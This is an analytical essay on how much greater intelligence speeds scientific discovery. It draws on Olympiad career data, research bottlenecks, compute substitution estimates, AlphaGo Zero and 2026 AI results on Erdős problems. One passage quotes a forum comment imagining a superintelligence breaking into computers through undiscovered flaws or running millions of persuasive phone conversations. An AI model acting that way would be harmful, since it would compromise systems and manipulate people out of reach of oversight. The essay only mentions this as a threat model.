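The International Mathematical Olympiad gives a more direct comparison between ability and discovery. Each country sends up to six school students, who try to solve six new problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) traced the later mathematical careers of all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16 out of 42.

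After adjusting for country and year, they found that each additional point went with:

- a 1-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics
- 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications
- 4.3 per cent more citations.

Compounded over all 42 points, this comes to about three times as many publications and six times as many citations. Points on the hardest problems best predicted later success.

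The largest differences were in the rarest achievements. Agarwal and Gaulé calculate that an Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten department. But only about 0.2 per cent of the contestants, roughly nine people, won a Fields Medal, so a few different decisions by the prize committee could have changed the ratio considerably.

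Part of the effect on publications is an effect on careers. Only about 22 per cent of contestants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and an excellent engineer would count as having published nothing. High scorers may also have enjoyed mathematics more, trained harder for the Olympiad and been keener to stay in the subject. Agarwal and Gaulé acknowledge that they are measuring a mixture of natural ability and practice.

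Winning an Olympiad medal might also help a contestant's career. To check this, Agarwal and Gaulé compared contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs, who had almost the same scores but different awards. In an earlier draft (2018), they concluded that the link between scores and later research reflected talent, not early success leading to more success. Olympiad problems still differ from research, because contestants know that a solution exists and have hours, not years, to find it.

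Contestants' countries of origin also mattered. Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries had about 29 per cent fewer publications and 43 per cent fewer citations than those from high-income countries. These percentages are converted from differences in logarithms of 0.34 and 0.56. On either measure, the gap was as large as that associated with scoring 12 points fewer, which is slightly more than the typical spread among contestants. Poorer universities and a greater need to earn money are likely causes, though Agarwal and Gaulé could not establish which mattered most.

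The effect of circumstances is probably larger among people who never reach an Olympiad. Agarwal and Gaulé cite research by Alex Bell and colleagues, who found that American children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-average incomes. Chollet is right that a good brain in a bad environment achieves much less than it could, but ability still matters, because scores predicted achievement among contestants from the same country.

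### When a star scientist dies

Knowing who made a discovery does not show how much would have been lost without that person. If the ablest mathematician in a field had become a banker, someone else might have proved the same theorem a year later, since people often make the same discovery independently. Able people also compete for a limited number of jobs. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed crowded out some American mathematicians. Adding up what each able person publishes therefore exaggerates how much they add to the total.

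Early deaths help to show how much leading scientists contribute to their colleagues' work, because the deaths usually have nothing to do with the state of the research. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. For a star with fifty co-authors, a loss of 6 per cent each would add up to the work of three scientists, on top of the star's own. The co-authors who worked on the most similar topics lost the most, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas and not just help with grants or introductions.

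But the field as a whole did not suffer in the same way. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 star scientists who died early. The stars' collaborators published much less in those fields afterwards, but people who had never worked with the stars published about 8 per cent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these outsiders were new to the field and drew on different earlier work. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader was alive.

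The newcomers' success counts against the idea that progress depends on a few irreplaceable people, but it is limited as evidence about greater ability. Each death removed one able person from a field that could recruit many others, so the study measures how replaceable one human is when others of similar ability are available. If a machine were well above the human range, no human could take over the work that only it could do. A star also has a laboratory, money and influence over what journals publish, so some of the newcomers' gains may have come from the end of that influence rather than from the loss of the star's intellect.

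### A century of rising test scores

The studies so far compare individuals within a population. Ideally, one would raise the ability of a whole population and watch what happened to science. Something like this appeared to happen in the twentieth century. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined results from 31 countries and found that intelligence test scores had risen by about 2.8 points per decade since 1909. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who drew attention to it.

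Over a century, the gain comes to 28 IQ points. If the whole bell curve had moved up that much, the proportion of people scoring above what was once 145 would have risen from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 8. Over much of the same period, research productivity in the United States fell about 41-fold. A sceptic could conclude that a large increase in mental ability did nothing for discovery.

That would follow only if the tests had measured the same ability throughout, and they probably had not. The gains were very uneven. Among American children between 1947 and 2002, Flynn found a rise of about 24 points on questions about how two things are alike, but only about 2 points on arithmetic. He thought people had become used to sorting things into abstract categories, as schools and modern jobs require. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?*, by Jelte Wicherts and colleagues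 (2004), compared the answers of different generations and found that the same score did not mean the same thing in each.

Flynn doubted that the gains in test scores reflected equal gains in intelligence. Dutch conscripts tested in 1982 scored about 20 points higher than those tested in 1952. He argued that such an increase in real intelligence should have filled the Netherlands with geniuses and caused a cultural renaissance, and he could find no sign of one. His argument assumes that greater intelligence would have led to more discovery, so anyone who accepts it cannot also use the Dutch gains to measure how much intelligence contributes to discovery.

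Even if some of the gain was real, the problems scientists worked on also changed, and nobody has an independent measure of how much harder they became. If greater ability had no effect, harder problems and other causes reduced research productivity 41-fold. If greater ability made each researcher four times as productive, those same causes must have reduced it 164-fold. Both accounts fit the record exactly. The average gain also may not have reached researchers, who come mostly from the upper end of the distribution and whose average ability may have fallen as the profession grew.

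### Beyond the highest human score

Even perfect data on people would leave the question of what happens above the human range. Suppose researchers found that scientific output doubled with every 15 IQ points, starting from 1 at a score of 100. They could describe the finding with either of two formulas, where s is the score:

- Curve A: output = 2^((s − 100)/15)
- Curve B: output = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−(s − 100)/15))

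On curve A, output keeps doubling for ever. Curve B starts out almost identically but levels off at 1,000.

| Score | Output on curve A | Output on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 130 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 160 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 200 | 102 | 92 |
| 250 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 300 | 10,321 | 912 |

The curves differ by about 1.5 per cent at an IQ of 160, near the top of what tests can measure, but at 300 one is eleven times as high as the other. Scientists' output varies a great deal even among people with the same score. If its spread were as large as its average, researchers would need about 18,000 people with a score of 160 to tell the curves apart. The two groups of profoundly gifted children from Johns Hopkins and Duke, most with estimated IQs of 160 or more, contained 579 people in total.

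The scores in the lower half of the table have another problem. An IQ score is a person's rank among other people. On the usual scale, only about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive. A machine could not have an IQ of 300 in this sense, because there is no population in which to rank it. Barak expected an algorithm to reach 300 soon, or whatever the highest possible score was, but he did not think this would reveal much about its effect on the world.

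A single scale may also be the wrong way to compare people with machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. An AI could be outstanding overall and still fail at tasks that people find obvious, and an excellent IQ score would not guarantee ability at anything else. People's abilities are uneven too, though less so. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 gifted adolescents who took tests of spatial ability, such as picturing how an object would look from another side. Those who held patents by the age of 48 tended to be stronger in spatial than verbal ability, while those who had published in the humanities or social sciences tended to be stronger in verbal ability. A machine with the same total score as a person could have far more uneven abilities than any human,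 so human results would be a poor guide to what it could do.

There are reasons to expect the curve to flatten in some fields. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that uncertainty grows quickly the further ahead one predicts, and that reducing it takes exponentially more computation. If the errors in a forecast double every day, a mind with initial measurements a thousand times as accurate can forecast only about ten days further ahead. This limits anyone predicting the weather or the stock market, but it matters much less for proving a theorem or designing a better engine, because the answer does not depend on small disturbances in the distant future.

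The curve could also become steeper, for example if a mind slightly above the human range could combine what all the specialists in a field know. Human data would not show this, because no human can do it. In a comment on *against intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader similarly argues that even if intelligence and power have little to do with each other among people, a superintelligence could break into computers through flaws nobody else had found, or hold millions of persuasive phone conversations at once. Finding the flaws would take ability, but holding the conversations would mostly take enough computers to run many copies.

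## What better thinking cannot hurry

Some parts of research take time however able the researchers are. Cells need days to grow, factories take years to build, and doctors who want to know whether a drug prevents strokes have to wait until some patients have had one. A better mind could go much faster than people have if slow or mistaken thinking set the historical pace of progress, but it might not if delays like these did. Nobody has measured how much past research time went to each, so the argument depends on particular fields and episodes.

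### Speed and judgement in a research cycle

Suppose a round of research takes 100 days, and the researchers spend 60 of them thinking and 40 running experiments. These figures are invented. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need 40 days for the experiments, so it would finish the round only 2.5 times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast would achieve most of this gain, shortening the round to 46 days, while thinking a hundred times as fast would shorten it to 40.6.

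If thinking takes up a share s of research time, infinitely fast thinking would make research 1/(1 − s) times as fast. That is about 1.1 times as fast if s is 10 per cent, and 20 times as fast if s is 95 per cent. Two people who agree about how fast a machine will think can therefore still expect very different results if they disagree about s.

Better judgement shortens the rest of the round. Suppose a researcher spends the 40 days on ten four-day experiments, and a more capable one would have seen that only two were worth doing.

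| Speed of thought | Ten experiments | Two experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 days | 68 days |
| Ten times human | 46 days | 14 days |
| Unlimited | 40 days | 8 days |

Speed alone makes the round 2.5 times as fast, and judgement alone about 1.5 times. Together they make it 12.5 times as fast, because each removes the delay that limited the gain from the other.

Money can also save time. A laboratory with ten sets of equipment could run all ten experiments at once and finish in four days, but only if none depends on the result of another.

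There is also a limit to how many tests good judgement can save. Suppose a machine has 1,000 components in a row, one of which is faulty, and each test takes a week. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 weeks on average. Testing half the row, then half of the faulty half, and so on takes at most ten. If every component is equally likely to be at fault, no researcher, however able, can guarantee finding the fault in fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities. But someone who could work out from old repair records that the fault must be in one of eight components would need only three tests.

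### Laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky suggests judging whether thought or equipment limits a field by looking at whether its instruments sit idle. Many laboratories shut overnight so that researchers can sleep, and he argues that nobody would allow this if the instruments were the main limit. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, so doubling the speed at which astronomers think would mostly make them more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. Mathematics is at the other extreme, since it needs almost nothing except thought.

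Dark windows at night are good evidence that most laboratories have spare equipment, but not that they have much of it. If a laboratory opens for ten hours a day and its busiest instrument runs all that time, researchers who never slept could do only 2.4 times as much work before they had to wait for the instrument. Some equipment is also in use after everyone has gone home, such as incubators with cultures growing in them. And some of the work that stops overnight is manual, such as moving liquids between tubes, which a faster thinker would not do any faster.

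Yudkowsky replies to the problem of slow instruments that nobody had much reason to pay for faster ones while human brains limited the pace of progress. If thinking became fast and cheap, he argues, the money would go to whatever was still slow. He acknowledges that new instruments take much longer to build than new software takes to write, so the wait could still delay an AI that was improving itself. Some laboratories make proteins to order within 72 hours. A mind that thought a million times as fast as a person would experience that delay as more than 8,000 years.

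He expects such a mind to use the time to get more out of the data people already have. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes a similar case against the claim that learning requires long interaction with the world. Chess players improve by studying published games, guessing each move and checking what the grandmaster played. An AI could likewise test its understanding of people against the conversations they have posted online. It could also learn the same thing from fewer examples than a person needs, in addition to going through them faster. According to the paper, though, physics would probably still need new experiments. Old data can rule out one of several competing theories only if the theories predict different results for something already measured.

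As an example of a way around slow laboratories, Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that if predicting protein structures turned out to be a purely intellectual problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow soon afterwards. The AI system AlphaFold has since provided a partial test. It predicts the structures so well that its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the nanotechnology has not followed. Yudkowsky was imagining a superintelligence that would go on to design the machines, so he need not give up the argument. But the case does show that progress may still be held up by a second problem after the first is solved.

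### Discoveries made twice and discoveries made late

Some delays come from missing prerequisites. Nobody could have invented the transistor before people learned about electricity. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first comes from a long series of discoveries that people had to make one after another. Faster thinking shortens such a series if the steps are thoughts, but not if they are experiments.

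In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). If several people reach the same idea at about the same time, the timing probably depends on when the necessary knowledge became available, and none of them was indispensable.

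The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that scientific discoveries are normally made by several people independently. He thought many seem to have only one discoverer because everyone else stopped work when they heard they had been beaten. But ability still mattered in his view, because a genius could do the work of many other scientists. He found that the physicist Lord Kelvin had taken part in at least 32 of these multiple discoveries, and that it had taken 30 other scientists to make the same ones.

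Simultaneous discovery is also evidence only of when people of roughly similar ability become able to solve a problem. If several children solve a riddle within seconds of hearing the third clue, that clue clearly mattered to them, but an adult might have needed only two.

Duplicate discoveries do not show that people find everything as soon as they can, since we would expect the same group of searchers to duplicate many discoveries and miss many others. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for an apple on a tree with 1,000 apples. About 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, which can make those discoveries look inevitable, but about 368 will have none.

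Inventions that came later than they could have are signs of that neglect. John Kay patented the flying shuttle in 1733. It let one person weave wide cloth that had needed two, and he made it from wood, cord and a little metal, all materials available to weavers for many centuries. A lack of scientific knowledge doesn't explain the delay, though an earlier weaver may have had the idea and found no one willing to pay for it.

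In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago who was not a doctor, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. He drew on two groups of already published papers that hardly ever cited each other. One reported that patients tended to have unusually thick blood and sticky platelets, and the other reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped patients whose condition had no other underlying cause.

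Swanson found the connection without a laboratory, so a mind that had read and understood all of medicine might find many more. But we can't tell from his example how many such connections exist, or what proportion would be confirmed in a trial. The trial still required patients and cold weather or its equivalent, however quickly someone had thought of the idea.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

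In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tries to estimate how much greater intelligence could speed up biology. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He suggests asking how much each addition of intelligence would help, or its marginal returns, as economists do for labour and land. A field short of data may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots.

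Amodei lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the slow pace of the outside world and a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some events are also too chaotic to predict, some actions would break the law or harm people, and the laws of physics rule out others. Amodei expects an able mind to find ways around many of these limits over time, such as by replacing animal experiments with faster experiments on cells.

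He guesses that such an AI would make biology at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He gives several reasons for thinking that ability limits these discoveries:

- The same few people often make more than one of them, which suggests skill and not a lucky search.
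- People could often have made them years earlier. Researchers had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.
- Many came from small projects that nobody considered promising, so money alone does not produce them.

Each of these has another possible explanation. Scientists who succeed once get more money and better students, which makes a second success easier. The small projects that people remember are the ones that worked. Part of the 25-year delay with CRISPR was a wait for other discoveries. Researchers noticed the repeated sequences in 1987, but it took until 2007 for an experiment to show that they helped bacteria resist viruses, and the gene-editing tool came five years after that. Abler researchers might have made those other discoveries sooner as well.

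Amodei doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is at least as fast on average. Both views can hold because experiments that must be done in sequence delay the first results but don't limit how many projects can run at once. If every treatment needs four rounds of experiments and each round takes six months, none can arrive for two years. But with enough laboratories, hundreds could go through the rounds at the same time and arrive together.

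The obvious objection to Amodei's forecast is that clinical trials are slow. He answers that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, within nine months. This answer is good for infections and fast-growing cancers but weaker for ageing. Amodei concedes that if AI did double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, people might not know it yet. An early measure of ageing would help, but researchers would first have to show that it was reliable.

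He may also have been too cautious. He doesn't expect more than a tenfold gain because experiments take time and have to build on one another. He adds only in a footnote that AI might choose its experiments better and learn more from each round. In the invented example, that made the work 12.5 times as fast instead of 2.5 times.

### Many bottlenecks and slow adoption

Magnus Vinding, who treats an intelligence explosion as an economic question, thinks thought contributes much less to progress. He sees human ability as part of a large network of tools, energy supplies and factories, all of which limit growth. Taking away every combustion engine in 1950 would have stopped economic growth as surely as taking away the engineers. Computers have been vastly better than people at arithmetic since about that time, yet the world economy grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the 1960s. Some technologies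 also have little room left to improve. Electric motors and pumps often turn about 90 per cent of the energy they use into useful work, so perfecting them would increase that work by only 11 per cent.

The combustion engine example shows that growth needed engines, but not what would happen if people had far more of them, or of any other single input. The slowdown is ambiguous too. If research needs both arithmetic and judgement, more arithmetic eventually stops helping and judgement becomes the limit. Someone who believes in high returns to intelligence would therefore also expect fast calculators to have little effect on growth. A pump can't get much more than 90 per cent efficient, but a farmer whose new crop needs half the water can do half the pumping. Vinding's best reply is that somebody still has to breed and plant the crop, and there are thousands of such substitutions to make.

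The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens after a discovery. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. People and firms must then adopt the products, and their use must spread through society, which may require new laws and new kinds of organisation. Programmers who use AI to write much more code, for example, have not released proportionally more software.

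The magazine Prospect reports a forecast that AI will take decades to transform most fields. Hospitals have tried systems that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but these often failed with real patients. Self-driving cars took longer than their makers expected because of rare events, such as a box falling off the lorry in front. If such an event happens once in a million kilometres, collecting 100 examples takes about 100 million kilometres of driving, and a faster computer doesn't make these events more frequent.

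But people can swerve around a falling box the first time they see one. So these systems need many examples at least partly because of how they learn, and better learning could reduce that need. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a regulator would still want the car tested over many kilometres before trusting it.

Slides by Narayanan also report that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He converts this into a rise in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of 25 per cent for each hour of use. Even if AI had done that work instantly, it would have saved at most 3.5 per cent of working time. A better system could save more than that only if people used it for more of their work, though they probably would if it were better.

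His historical comparison is with electric power. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Part of the delay came from having to work out the new layout, which a more capable mind might have seen at once. The rest came from owners not wanting to pull down old buildings that were still useful.

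The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption of early systems is indeed poor evidence about much more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a more important gap concerning discovery. They maintain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself, because benefits and risks come from putting AI to use. That may be right about hospitals and factories, but an AI company can use its own system on the day it finishes it, and an idea can be correct years before anyone adopts it. Slow adoption does more to delay a greater intelligence's effects on society than to limit what it can discover.

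### Whether thinking can replace computing power

For an intelligence explosion, these limits matter most in AI research, where the slow input is computing power for experiments. A company that automated all its researchers could do far more thinking, but for some time it would have the same computers. Research could speed up a great deal if thinking can replace computing power, for example through better-chosen experiments. Otherwise, the extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

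Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose researchers become 1 per cent more expensive compared with computing power. If a company responds by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. In a standard formula, research effort depends on computing power C and thinking L like this, if both have equal weight:

effort = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

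The table shows what happens when the amount of thinking rises and computing power stays the same.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times as much thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | no limit |
| 0.893 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

When σ is below 1, effort can speed up research only up to a limit, and thinking alone can hardly sustain an acceleration. But if σ is only just below 1, the limit is so high that research could speed up enormously before reaching it.

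*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, a measure of how easily thinking can replace computing power. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compares the computing power each company used per employee with the costs of employees and computing power. In the first version of the estimate, σ is 2.58, which means thinking replaces computing power easily. In the second, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace computing power at all.

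The first version counts computing power, which became much cheaper relative to staff. The companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as you would expect if they could easily use computing in place of staff. The second version counts experiments near the scale of the largest models, which became more expensive. If the price of computing falls to a tenth while the largest model grows a thousandfold, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times as much. The companies still spent a growing share on computing, as if they could not manage without such experiments.

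Which version is right depends on whether small experiments show what will happen in large models, and the data cannot settle that. Whitfill and Wu use a news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. The number of full-scale experiments in their data is therefore nearly constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff figures do not separate researchers from salespeople. They say their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but when they calculated computing prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.893, crossing 1.

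They also treat all researchers as equally able. Their σ concerns whether more thinking can replace computing power, so we can learn little from it about better thinking. Ability could enter their model through another quantity, how far researchers can scale down an experiment and still trust the result, but they hold it fixed. If human researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size and a more capable AI could learn from experiments a millionth of it, the same computers could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments, even with σ at zero.

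Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a newsletter article responding to a forecast that AI would make AI research 100 times as fast, gives reasons to doubt that research judgement will be easy to automate. It describes much of the work as looking through messy data, forming hunches and risking a large training run on one of them. The writer's team once found that a small set of examples about following instructions also improved a model's mathematics, which nobody had been aiming for. Companies are also short of computing power and unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to automated researchers. These are reasonable doubts about AI that is good only at coding, but they are weaker for a system with better hunches than the people who now decide which training runs to fund.

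### Old bottlenecks and human minds

People have overcome many bottlenecks even though they could not improve their own minds. For instance, the cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades.

How long a bottleneck lasted in the past depended partly on how long people took to think of a way around it. Suppose biologists waited twenty years for a new kind of microscope because it took someone fifteen years to think of the design and another five to build it. The historical record would show a twenty-year delay caused by poor equipment, but a mind that saw the design immediately would have waited only the five years needed to build it.

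The same history can also make other limits on progress look less serious than they are. Thinking has always been scarce, so people have seldom had enough of it to find out what would hold them back next. A laboratory with five researchers and one microscope may never have a queue for the microscope, so its records would not show how long the queue would be with five thousand researchers.

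## What machines have done with and without human knowledge

AI systems differ in ability much more than people throughout history did, and their designers can sometimes choose how much human knowledge to give them. Designers came closest to giving none with systems that play the board game Go.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

People have played Go for thousands of years, and today's best players grew up studying old games and losing to stronger opponents. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had also learned from human games. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through practice, and trained another to predict the winner. The training took several months.

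In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it taught itself by repeating three steps:

1. A neural network looks at the board and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. The program looks ahead, mostly along the promising moves, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. It plays whole games against itself in this way.
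3. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the program chose and to the actual winners. The next games then start from better estimates.

At first, the program placed stones at random. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games it played against that version, using 4 specialised chips while its opponent used 48.

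This result exaggerates the benefit of starting without human games, because DeepMind had also given AlphaGo Zero a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of games, each of two design changes added about 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it had almost the same design but had started from human games and used some features written by hand. The table gives the programs' Elo ratings with five seconds of thinking per move.

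| Program | What it learned from | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | human games, then practice | 3,739 | beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | human games, then practice | 4,858 | beat leading professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | the rules and practice | 5,185 | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. At first it played better than the self-taught program, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The imitator remained better at predicting human moves.

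AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that nobody had known. But it was late to learn "ladders", a series of captures that can run across the board, which human players learn near the beginning. Someone who knew only how people learn Go might have thought ladders had to come first.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo Zero against two of Chollet's inferences. No human, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten the world's best players, so AlphaGo Zero is evidence against the inference that the best human performance shows roughly what any mind could do. AlphaGo Zero also surpassed centuries of human work on Go in three days, which is evidence against the inference that no single system will get much further on a problem civilisation has put a great deal of effort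 into.

One counterexample refutes either inference as a general rule, but it does not show which other fields are like Go. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, so it could calculate the result of any move, and every game ended with a definite winner. It could also practise very quickly. A person who played two games a day for forty years would play about 29,000 games, and AlphaGo Zero played nearly 170 times as many in three days. Its success shows what a program can learn from a vast amount of easily obtained experience, but it shows less about how well a program would learn from a small amount.

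If each of AlphaGo Zero's games had been a day-long experiment, running them one after another would have taken more than 13,000 years. The games were played in batches of 25,000, so 25,000 laboratories working in parallel could have finished all 196 batches in a little over six months. Yudkowsky remarks that human civilisation also taught itself, without help from aliens. But people had to practise in the real world, where trials are slow and the results are often unclear.

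In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that techniques like those DeepMind had used for Go could be applied to other "structured problems", such as protein folding. When DeepMind later built AlphaFold, it trained the system on protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, because no set of rules could easily generate them.

AlphaGo Zero also depended on human knowledge of how to build a learning machine, though it used no human knowledge of Go. Its engineers took the design of its network from research on image recognition and its method of looking ahead from earlier Go programs.

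### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics, like Go, needs hardly any physical experiments, and a computer can check a finished proof written in the programming language Lean. But mathematics is harder than Go in one way, because an unfinished proof has no score to show whether it is on the right track.

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 of those were still unsolved in the summer of 2026. AI had solved several by then, but in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) consider such demonstrations no substitute for a systematic study. AI companies had disclosed little about how many problems they tried or how much they spent. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore set up a test with a fixed set of problems and a fixed budget, which it describes in *Announcing FrontierMath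 Erdős* (2026).

Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered both difficult and important. Five AI models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

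| Problem | Astra's successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| the other 63 problems | 0 of 172 |

Astra solved two problems in the official test, 74 and 126. It solved both on every attempt, so its lead over the other models was probably not luck. Trying more than once helped with problems 548 and 571. But Astra failed 172 times in a row on the remaining problems, which suggests that its average chance of solving one was below about 2 per cent per attempt, so running a few more copies would probably have achieved little.

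Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. OpenAI published many of the new solutions together, having used an unreleased model. That model solved problems that Astra, an older model, had repeatedly failed to solve, which suggests that greater ability achieved something that more attempts by Astra had not. However, OpenAI did not follow Epoch AI's rules, so a larger budget may account for part of the difference.

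The official score of two also understates what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge project. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Most of the extra length came from one earlier theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

The October release was far larger than anything Epoch AI had tested. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced it on 6 October, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* counts 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, includes the claim that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour.

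All that is known about how the model worked comes from OpenAI. The company gave it about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group of results answers one problem, the published results cover about 9 per cent of the problems the model tried. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. Most needed only one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

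Much of the work has still not been fully checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* reported in late November 2026 that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. A company representative had said that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on the same work, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. It also revised 14 more.

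Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, some possibly serious, in those without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model solves a broad range of problems or only certain kinds.

A Lean proof does not remove every doubt either. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. This is the problem of whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the argument in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem,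 and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

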